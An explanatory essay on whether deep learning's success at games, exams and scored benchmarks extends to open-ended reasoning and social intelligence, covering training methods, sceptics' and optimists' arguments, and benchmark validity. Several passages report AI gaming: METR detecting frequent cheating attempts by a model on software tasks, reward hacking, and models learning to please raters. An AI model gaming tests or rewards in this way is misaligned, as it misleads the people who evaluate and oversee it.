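# Whether deep learning that excels at tests and games can extend to reasoning and social intelligence

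## How deep learning systems learn from scores

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train many-layered neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers, called weights, to reduce an error or raise a score. It produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go and the language models that now outscore specialists on written science exams. In both cases, results could be checked easily. AI forecasters have long disagreed about how well the method can work where no such check exists, such as in open-ended judgement or dealing with other people. Much of the disagreement concerns how the training works.

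### Weights, errors and rewards

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or a code for each piece of a text. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. They start out as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless.

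Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error, a single number that measures how far the output is from the wanted one. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would lower the error. It then moves every weight a small step in that direction, w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples. Nothing in this procedure specifies the rules of the subject. The weights end up at values that give a low error, and researchers find out afterwards what the network can do.

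Language models get most of their breadth from pre-training, a first stage in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Suppose the collection contains the line "27 + 48 = 75". Given the text up to the equals sign, the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, including, say, 0.30 for "75". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Changing the weights so that the probability rises to 0.35 lowers the error to about 1.05. The model gets better at addition without a separate lesson because sums occur in text, and a network that can add predicts them better than one that cannot. The same process applies to grammar, chemistry, and conversations in novels between characters who misunderstand one another.

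Predicting text differs from answering correctly, since people also write down wrong sums. A later stage of training therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. Suppose the model produces eight answers to the same sum, 27 + 48. They differ because the software picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. Three answers are 75, four are 65 because they dropped the carried ten, and one is 76. A verifier, here a one-line program that compares the final number with 75, gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves +0.625 for each right answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. These differences set the direction and strength of the adjustment, so the three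 right answers, including their working, become more probable and the five wrong ones less probable. On the next round, perhaps four of the eight will be right.

In symbols, each weight moves in proportion to Σ (rᵢ − r̄)·∂ln p(yᵢ)/∂w, where yᵢ is one of the tries, p(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to it, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Practical versions add refinements, such as a limit on how far one round can move the weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made a method of this family famous. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the method compares groups of outputs against predefined rules and needs neither labelled data nor a second network to evaluate the tries.

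If all eight tries fail, every reward equals the average, so the differences are zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed. A model trained this way therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time, and it gets to that point mostly through pre-training. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a try that reaches 75 through two mistakes that cancel out is reinforced as much as one with sound working.

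### A game player and a language model

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, had a much simpler source of reward, the result of the game. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), a paper sceptical of neural networks as a route to general intelligence, describes how it learned. The network first studied 30 million moves from 160,000 human games, which brought it to a decent level. It then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. During a match, the network picked out promising moves and estimated the chance of winning, while a search program looked ahead along the lines the network rated highly. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used no human games and surpassed both people and the earlier programs through self-play alone.

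Self-play works so well at Go because the rules supply everything needed for training. A computer can easily play out any number of games, and the opponent improves in step with the player. One side wins every game, so the system never faces the problem of eight failures in eight attempts. This is why AlphaGo Zero could learn starting from random play.

A language model could hardly start learning from scores without prior training, because random strings of letters would almost never form a correct proof and there would be no success to reinforce. Developers therefore start with the pre-trained network and use whatever rewards are available. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a known one, and in coding, it runs the software against a set of tests. No such program exists for a letter of condolence or a piece of advice, so developers ask people which of two responses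 they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and provide the score. A score can therefore record whether a sum is correct or estimate what people will like.

AlphaGo had only one task. Its victories are evidence that training on a score can make a system better than humans at the scored task, but they are almost no evidence, in either direction, about whether such training broadens a system's abilities. Language models can provide such evidence because they start reinforcement learning with a wide range of half-formed abilities, and researchers can check which of these change when the reward concerns only a few.

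### Terms for measuring the result

Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model generalises when it succeeds on cases that did not occur in its training. For example, a model that has practised 27 + 48 and then gets 36 + 59 right has generalised, but only to a similar problem. A model can fail when a new case differs from its training in ways that people barely notice. According to Sublime, AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, could at first handle only the maps it knew, whereas even weak human players can handle a new one.

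Transfer occurs when training a model on some tasks improves its performance on tasks it was not trained on. For example, practice at arithmetic might make a model better at spotting contradictions in a contract. To show that it did, researchers need to compare how well the model spots contradictions before and after the practice, because a model that is good at both tasks may already have learned both from text.

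A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model runs. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measured horizon also depends on how the test is scored. When METR (2026), an independent AI testing organisation, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

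### What the success amounts to

A few results give the scale of it.

- **2016:** AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol at Go.
- **2025:** Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reaches 93%, against 81.2% for human experts, as Stanford HAI records.
- **November 2026:** In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), language models find 133 new best trade-offs in a programming puzzle game, including three outright speed records.
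- **November 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, averages 54.6% on the long engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench* (2026).

The puzzle game resembles Go more than an examination. Players write tiny programs for a fictional computer, and the game scores each working program on its speed, the number of processors it uses and its number of instructions. Enthusiasts had spent a decade improving their solutions on a public leaderboard. Wincon gave 16 models the game and its manual, withheld the leaderboard and allowed 10 to 45 minutes a puzzle. The models beat the human record on 18 of the 55 puzzles, though within days players had improved on most of the models' programs. Still, the record-beating programs were not copies of leaderboard entries, since they beat every entry for their puzzles.

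The engineering result is less impressive than the others but probably more informative. The benchmark has only 26 tasks, and the approximate 95% interval for the leading score runs from 46.2% to 63.0%. *OWE-Bench* also reports the score each model would get if only the best of its eight graded attempts at each task counted. Claude Fable 5.2 would score 68.3%, and the seven strongest models would gain between 13.7 and 18.3 points. Reinforcement learning can use this gap between a model's ordinary and best attempts, as in the eight tries at a sum, provided that there is a way to identify the best attempt.

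If a person achieved results like these, we could infer a lot about their other abilities. Someone who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, can presumably read a clock. Stanford HAI compares AI performance on these two tasks. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in March 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, which got 50.6% right, against about 90% for people. Because these are different systems, the comparison describes the state of the field rather than the abilities of one model. When models misread a clock, their median error ranged from about one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

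That figure is already out of date. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%. Illingworth (2026), in the September newsletter article *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max now leads the models with 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. The gap has therefore shrunk from about 76 points to 24 in a year. The newest number is second-hand, but it is consistent with other recent work. For an experiment on generated images in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as automatic clock readers because of their ClockBench performance. The best models can now tell the time, though still unreliably.

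Illingworth thinks that clock reading improved because it became a benchmark. A clock face has a right answer, and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Targeted training can have this effect. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), a small open model read 16.8% of clean test clocks to within the tightest tolerance, and 67.2% after training designed for dials. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, read 22.0%. But the gains from such training may not carry over to unfamiliar clocks. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues, who trained models further on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but failed on real photographs, distorted dials and thinner hands.

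What models see most often also seems to shape how they read clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than a fifth of real-world clock images, although few clocks in the test showed that time. Advertisers often photograph watches set to 10:10. The experiment by Güzelant and colleagues hints at a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6's readings matched the requested time for 71.8% of generated clocks meant to show quarter-hours, but for only 50.7% of those meant to show other times. The figures for an older network built only to read clocks were 77.7% and 77.6%, so GPT-5.6 probably misreads less common times more often, rather than the clocks for those times being less accurate.

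The weakness with clocks is narrower than a general weakness in vision or spatial understanding, and nobody would have guessed its limits from the exam results. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which has AI agents draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 interior photographs, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ties the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random drawing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1.

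No one can tell from the ClockBench scores alone whether developers trained their models specifically on clocks or whether clock reading improved along with everything else. Memorised answers are an unlikely cause because Safar keeps the full set of test clocks private, as The Decoder reported. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page leaves open whether more of the existing methods will be enough or whether the task needs a new approach. Specific training would make the year's progress another case of a system improving at what somebody chose to score, while general improvement would mean that models got better at reading clocks without anyone scoring that ability in training. The same uncertainty applies to reasoning and social intelligence, where the stakes are larger and answers are harder to mark, because it is unclear which abilities such training produces beyond the scored tasks.

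## The argument that success on scored tasks will not carry over

If clock reading improved only because somebody scored it, a sceptic can predict that AI models will keep improving at whatever developers can mark automatically and stall on other tasks. Critics have defended parts of this forecast for years, usually without writing down all the steps of the argument, which are set out below.

1. Current methods improve mainly what people can score.
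2. Skill gained on scored tasks stays close to those tasks.
3. General reasoning and social intelligence consist largely of tasks with no score.
4. Current methods will therefore level off short of human ability in both.

The first two premises are empirical, and researchers can test them by comparing models before and after training. The third depends partly on definitions. Reasoning here means reaching conclusions by combining steps, including on problems whose solutions the system could not have recalled, and social intelligence means understanding other people and acting well among them. How much of either has no score depends on how broadly one defines it and on how many of the tasks people have found a way to score.

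Even if all three premises are true today, the conclusion is about the future, so it also depends on nobody finding a usable score for the remaining tasks or a method that doesn't need one. This is a large assumption, since reward models already supply a rough score for tasks that once had none, such as writing letters of condolence. A new score would let current methods continue past the predicted limit, while a new method would leave that limit in place but make it unimportant for AI as a whole.

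If success on scored tasks transfers only weakly to open-ended judgement, progress in judgement will be slow, but it will plateau only if transfer is close to zero or useful scored tasks run out. As an invented example, suppose a panel of experts rates people's judgement at 80 and a model's at 40, and every 10 points the model gains on scored tasks raise its judgement by 2 points. If the model can gain only 60 more points on scored tasks, its judgement stops at 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. If developers keep adding harder scored tasks, its judgement keeps rising and reaches 80 after a gain of 200 points.

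### Marcus and the limits of the training data

*Deep Learning*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), gave the second premise its fullest early defence. Marcus listed ten concerns about the method and traced many of them to one weakness, which he had first seen in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had never pushed the last digit towards 1. A person would have noticed that the task was copying. Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond the region the examples cover, which he called the training space.

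By 2018 networks were far larger, and Marcus saw the same pattern in other people's results. In a widely watched video, DeepMind's Atari-playing system seemed to have discovered that the best way to win Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball and paddle, is to dig a tunnel through the wall. A more efficient successor to that system failed when researchers at Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

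Marcus also made an early version of the third premise. He objected that "life is not a Kaggle competition", referring to the website where programmers compete for the best result on a neatly packaged dataset. He thought that no training set could supply the best way to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, or tell a student whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience. He added some questions that people answer without practice, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. These examples are less alike than he suggested, because the carrot question has a right answer that anyone can score, while a student who chooses one major may never learn whether the other would have been better.

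The age of this evidence matters because each network in these examples learned from data for a particular task or game, without the broad pre-training that language models now get. Marcus left room for change by putting the words "thus far" in nine of his ten headings. His conclusion was about the limits of deep learning on its own, since he wanted to combine it with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He returned to those limits in a 2022 essay about the field "hitting a wall". He also proposed a direct test of transfer, which a system would pass if learning one first-person shooter made it better at another with entirely different images and equipment, but not if it merely learned many games separately.

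Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning, and this concession turned out to be important. If a network fails on cases its training examples don't cover, developers can try training it on a wider range of examples. Marcus foresaw this reply and thought that the added examples would help more with flat images than with language.

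### Other routes to the same forecast

*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, collects published reasons to doubt that known techniques, without "qualitatively new ideas", will produce machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some of the reasons concern abilities that these techniques supposedly cannot supply, including causal models, which represent what causes what; compositionality, or building new meanings out of familiar parts; common sense; and transfer.

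The claim that deep learning lacks transfer restates the second premise. The lack of the other abilities leads to the same forecast without reference to scores, since a system without causal models will presumably fall short however its developers score it. AI Impacts points out that an opponent can reply either that human-level intelligence does not require a given ability or that current methods can produce it.

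The catalogue also contains outside-view arguments, which ignore how a method works and look at the record of similar efforts. Researchers have wrongly predicted human-level AI before. Goals set decades ago, such as skilful handling of objects with a robot arm and open-ended question answering, were still out of reach. Some sciences are also slow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that 99 years passed between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and their detection, and he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's list to the survey that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made during the field's first cycle of debate.

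This record is a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but it doesn't suggest that progress will stop specifically where tasks are no longer scored. Open-ended question answering has since become an everyday use of chatbots. AI Impacts took no stance on the strength of the arguments it listed, so the length of the list doesn't show how strong they are.

According to the Templeton Foundation, Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, rejects the story of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control, as an account of current AI systems. She offers instead the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. This fits a 2025 *Science* article she wrote with Farrell, Shalizi and Evans, which Gopnik lists in *Theoretical and Review Papers*. Its title describes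 large AI models as "cultural and social technologies". If a model's abilities are mostly ones that people have already put into writing, it should do well on questions with established answers and worse where somebody has to find out something new. That would support the second premise, although the division would be between old and new knowledge, and some new discoveries are easy to check.

### Pinker, Aaronson and the appeal to scale

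In June 2022, when debate about language models centered on GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated on Aaronson's blog whether making models larger could overcome these problems. In Aaronson's account, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), their main disagreement was over whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea.

Pinker argued that we should not expect success at one task to carry over to others, because skill belongs to a mechanism built for a purpose. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, which implies that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The best automated driver need not be a good babysitter. GPT-3 was built to continue a text, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions, and Pinker doubted that more of the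 same training would teach the model to do that. He also pointed out that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

Aaronson answered by imagining a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours. If the brain is a kind of computer, such a program is possible in principle, and almost anyone would call it superintelligent. Whether people can build one is then an engineering question. Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius in many fields, and that a thousandfold increase in speed helps little in a search through exponentially many theories. Aaronson answered the second point by saying that the program would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that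 search as well as the extra speed.

Aaronson had the stronger argument in that exchange. His example refutes the claim that no machine could ever have broad ability, but it does not show that larger language models lead to such ability. He accepted that someone could consistently believe that all progress so far had covered 0% of the distance, and he expected to know much more by the end of the decade.

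Pinker cited as evidence that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show how well it could fake one, but that is no longer true. His point about the pace of science is stronger. Data from particle accelerators and clinical trials arrive only as fast as the experiments run, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science as much. The same delay affects training, because a task can have a good score that arrives years too late for a model to learn from it.

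### Sutskever's two students

Although Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the deep learning boom and later worked on GPT-3, he shares one of the sceptics' concerns. In November 2025, by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models generalise far worse than people do.

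Sutskever was puzzled that models do very well on hard tests while their economic effect seems to lag well behind. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when a programmer asks it to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, but he also had an explanation based on how developers choose training tasks. In pre-training they could use all the available data, so they hardly had to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build, and because they want good benchmark results on release day, they take inspiration from the benchmarks, inadvertently, he thought. Patel remarked that the human researchers were then the ones doing the real reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

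This would explain the first premise. If developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests, and models' skills extend only to similar tasks, test results will overstate how useful the models are. Sutskever offered this as a conjecture based on what he had heard about the companies, without measurements to support it.

To make this intuitive, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming, in which entrants race to solve set problems. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations to train them on. When Patel asked what the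 second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

The example is persuasive partly because it combines two claims. The first is that a high score after 100 hours of practice is strong evidence of general talent, while the same score after 10,000 hours may come mostly from the practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had built a definition of intelligence on a similar distinction in 2019. The second claim is that the practice doesn't improve anything else. The story supports only the first claim, since it gives no reason to think that the 10,000 hours made the first student a worse programmer or did no good outside contests.

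Time spent practicing one skill is time not spent learning others, which limits the students more than it limits models. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first student's 10,000 hours of practice take five years, and the second student can use that time to learn to design software and work with colleagues. Developers have limited computing power, but they can train one model on contests, law and chemistry together. Such a model resembles a person who has practiced for 10,000 hours in every subject that has practice problems. Even if it has little of the second student's talent, it may need that talent less often because fewer tasks will be new to it.

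Pre-training is another difference, because neither student has read most of what people have written. Patel suggested that it might amount to 10,000 hours of free practice in everything. Sutskever doubted that it has any human counterpart, because a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. A further difference is that the second student will keep learning at work. Sutskever aims for a system that does the same, more like an eager and very bright teenager than a finished expert.

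Sutskever also gave a human example of high test performance without judgement. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, and he seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought emotions were something like a value function, which in machine learning is an estimate, partway through a task, of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Without such an estimate, the only signal in training is the reward for the finished answer, perhaps thousands of steps later. A single patient, remembered from reading, can show only that a person may do well on tests and still lack judgement, not that the same happens in models or for the same reason.

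Sutskever thought deep learning could learn value functions. When Patel mentioned that DeepSeek's researchers had found this hard, he replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He also thought that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. He saw generalisation as the deeper problem. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming, so he inferred that people have a better way of learning. He took this as proof that such a way can exist, though he allowed that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume.

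Sutskever therefore predicted that what companies are doing now will "go some distance and then peter out", still improving but never becoming a learner like a person. He expected such a learner in 5 to 20 years, built on ideas he declined to describe. He accepts something close to the argument's conclusion about current methods, but rejects the assumption that nobody will find other methods. He also weakens the third premise a little, because he thinks self-play, the kind of training that worked for Go, is good for negotiation, conflict and certain social skills, since playing against an opponent produces a result.

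### Amodei's case for breadth

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Patel a very different account in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Both men had a commercial interest in their answers, because Sutskever's company is betting on a new approach and Anthropic is betting on extending the present one.

Amodei answers the second premise with the history of language models. Early models learned from narrow collections of text. GPT-1, as he remembered it, trained largely on fan fiction, and improvement on that material did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that its training data had not contained in that form. He believes that reinforcement learning is now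 going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are adding many other tasks. They aim to include enough variety for the skill to become general without covering every task, just as nobody tried to show a language model every possible sentence.

He also reported that results on these tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, as they did in pre-training, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. This is evidence that the method keeps working on the tasks used in training, though equal gains take more and more training. It does not show whether results also improve on other tasks.

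Patel raised an objection he associated with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. If models could really learn as people do, companies would not need to pay for purpose-built exercises in using Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed that models need trillions of words and people do not, which he called a genuine puzzle, though probably one that doesn't matter. He compared training to a process between evolution and individual learning, since a network starts from random weights and a brain does not. Once trained, he said, a model learns well from material in its input, such as a very long document. That would answer part of the complaint that the second student keeps learning on the job, at least for as long as the material stays in the input.

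Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". About half of his remaining doubt concerned disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest concerned tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. When Patel said that this emphasis suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, Amodei answered that models were already generalising substantially from verifiable to unverifiable tasks, which was why he was almost sure. He gave no figures for this in that exchange. He said he could be wrong if models mastered everything verifiable and carried much of that ability over to other tasks, but still could not do the rest. Sceptics predict much the same outcome, so they and Amodei disagree mainly about how likely it is.

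The comparison with pre-training is weak because reinforcement learning can add only tasks that come with some reward, while web text included love letters, arguments and novels, so collecting more of it also brought in unscored activities. Moving from mathematics to code to spreadsheets widens the range of checkable work, but it is unclear whether planning a Mars mission lies between those tasks or outside them all. This applies Marcus's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation to skills instead of numbers. Amodei can reply that he counts people's preferences among the usable rewards, which brings in advice and fiction, although the model then learns to please its raters.

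Amodei's three examples also lack a score for different reasons. Engineers can calculate the fuel for a Mars mission, but they find out whether the whole plan works only years later, and perhaps only once. Nobody can write a test in advance for a discovery like CRISPR, because part of the achievement is seeing what is worth looking for. Better simulators might let engineers judge the mission plan sooner, but they would not help score the novel, because readers who have finished it still disagree about whether it is good.

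## What a test score measures, and which tasks can be scored

The premise that current methods improve mainly what people can score is harder to check than it sounds. A model's score can rise without any improvement in the ability people care about, and developers can score almost anything if they accept a poor measure.

### Giving a machine an exam meant for people

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or trait that people use it to measure. Testers can't observe an ability like reasoning directly, so they infer it from answers. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, sets a strict standard for validity, under which the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose problems came from a popular tutorial site. The same models come top on every run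 because they trained on that site and memorized the solutions. Their scores are perfectly repeatable but are poor evidence that they can program.

Exams for people cover only a small part of what a job requires. As Communications of the ACM explains, examiners infer general competence from a few questions, and they justify the inference by comparing human test-takers' results with other measures of their performance. A bar exam, which licenses lawyers, doesn't need to test whether candidates can calm a nervous client, because those who know the law can usually learn to do that too.

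GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* objected that OpenAI might have tested the model on its training data, and that exams for humans are meaningless for bots. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that a pass shows only that a model can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. This slightly understates what a pass shows, since answering unfamiliar legal questions correctly takes some legal ability. But a pass is weak evidence about the rest of a lawyer's job.

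In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that examiners don't test abilities they can take for granted in people. A program might therefore correctly answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to tell whether a watermelon can be folded. Davis also describes a dataset of sentence pairs on which programs seemed to work out whether the second sentence followed from the first. Researchers later found that a program could judge this fairly accurately without seeing the first sentence. The people who wrote the pairs had often made a contradiction by adding a negation, and the programs had learned this pattern.

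Davis was writing about GPT-3 and earlier systems, and the best models now rarely fail simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Repetition alone explains some of that drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. Still, it would be surprising for a person to miscount mugs once in thirty tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

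Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise and fall together, which might suggest a general ability like the one psychologists infer in people. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that much of this pattern reflects model size, which has no counterpart in people. Larger models do better at most things. A child's vocabulary and shoe size also rise together, because both grow with age, but teaching the child new words doesn't increase their shoe size. Similarly, if mathematics and tact improve together only because larger models are better at both, further training in mathematics may do nothing for tact.

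Personality and attitude questionnaires transfer to models even less well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes with their behaviour in related tasks. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more of that prejudice in their behaviour. The problem may lie more with the questionnaires than with the idea that models have stable traits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers to personality inventories lack the structure found in people's answers, but that the values expressed in their free-form writing largely matched a standard human pattern.

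These doubts apply to failures as well as successes. If sceptics reject an olympiad medal as evidence that a model can reason generally, they can't treat its inability to read a clock as strong evidence that it can't. The Stanford chapter points out that AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can alter a model's training and see which scores change.

### What researchers have chosen to score

Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and 40.7% used no other method. Language models served as judges in 17.1%, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review ends with papers from 2024, so model judges are probably more common now.

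Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics contest, to show how borrowed questions can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Nearly half of the definitions that benchmark authors gave for what they were measuring were also contested. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed their views by walking to different parts of the room, and there was almost no agreement on how to define reasoning in AI.

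Benchmarks also influence which methods survive. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), AI methods did no better than simple statistics on a 1987 speech benchmark, and this result helped bring on a long slump in funding, which the ImageNet image test of 2012 helped end. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observes that researchers ignored statisticians' advice to lock test questions away and shared them freely, and that the field advanced anyway. He nevertheless thinks that test results deceive people, "especially when comparing humans and machines", in the words of his book's summary. Both can be true because a benchmark can correctly identify the better of two programs while giving a misleading idea of how either compares with a person.

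All this supports the first premise, though partly for a reason that has little to do with deep learning. Researchers improve what they can measure, whatever method they use. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

### Degrees of checkability

A task is checkable if a program can score its result cheaply, quickly and reliably. Most tasks meet these conditions only in part. The table puts some examples in rough order, with rough guesses at how long each takes to check.

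| Task | Who or what checks it | Time for one check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a game of Go | A program that applies the rules | Under a second | Nothing about who won |
| A proof in a formal language | A program that verifies each step | Usually seconds or minutes | Whether the theorem is the intended one, or interesting |
| Code with unit tests | A program that runs the code | Seconds to hours | Bugs in cases without a test |
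| Code a maintainer would accept | An experienced developer | Minutes to hours | Trouble that appears after release |
| A business plan | Investors, then customers | Hours for an opinion, years for a result | Luck, and how other plans would have done |
| A novel | Readers | Days | Whatever other readers would see in it |
| Consoling a friend | The friend | Minutes | Whether the friend is just being polite |

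Feedback on a task can be good on one of cost, speed and reliability but poor on another. A friend's reaction to condolences is quick and free, but it is hard to interpret, and nobody can try eight different condolences on the same friend to see which works best. A business eventually produces a fairly clear result, but years too late to train a model.

These differences matter a great deal in reinforcement learning because it requires so many checks. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and the model makes eight tries at each. A program that checks one result per second would finish all 80,000 in less than a day, while an expert who needs an hour per result would take 40 working years. Testing a finished model requires far fewer checks, so developers can use expert graders for tests even where they can't afford them for training.

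### When the answer key is wrong

Code with unit tests is a standard example of a checkable task, but two audits by OpenAI found that the checks are much less reliable than they look. In SWE-bench, a model gets a description of a real bug or missing feature in a public software project and has to change the code. The model succeeds if the changed code passes the project's tests, which the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

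Even after that review, many of the tests were bad. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

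The 138 problems were unusually hard for o3, so the share that were flawed, 59.4%, doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But that share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the slower progress may have reflected the limits of the test rather than a plateau in programming ability.

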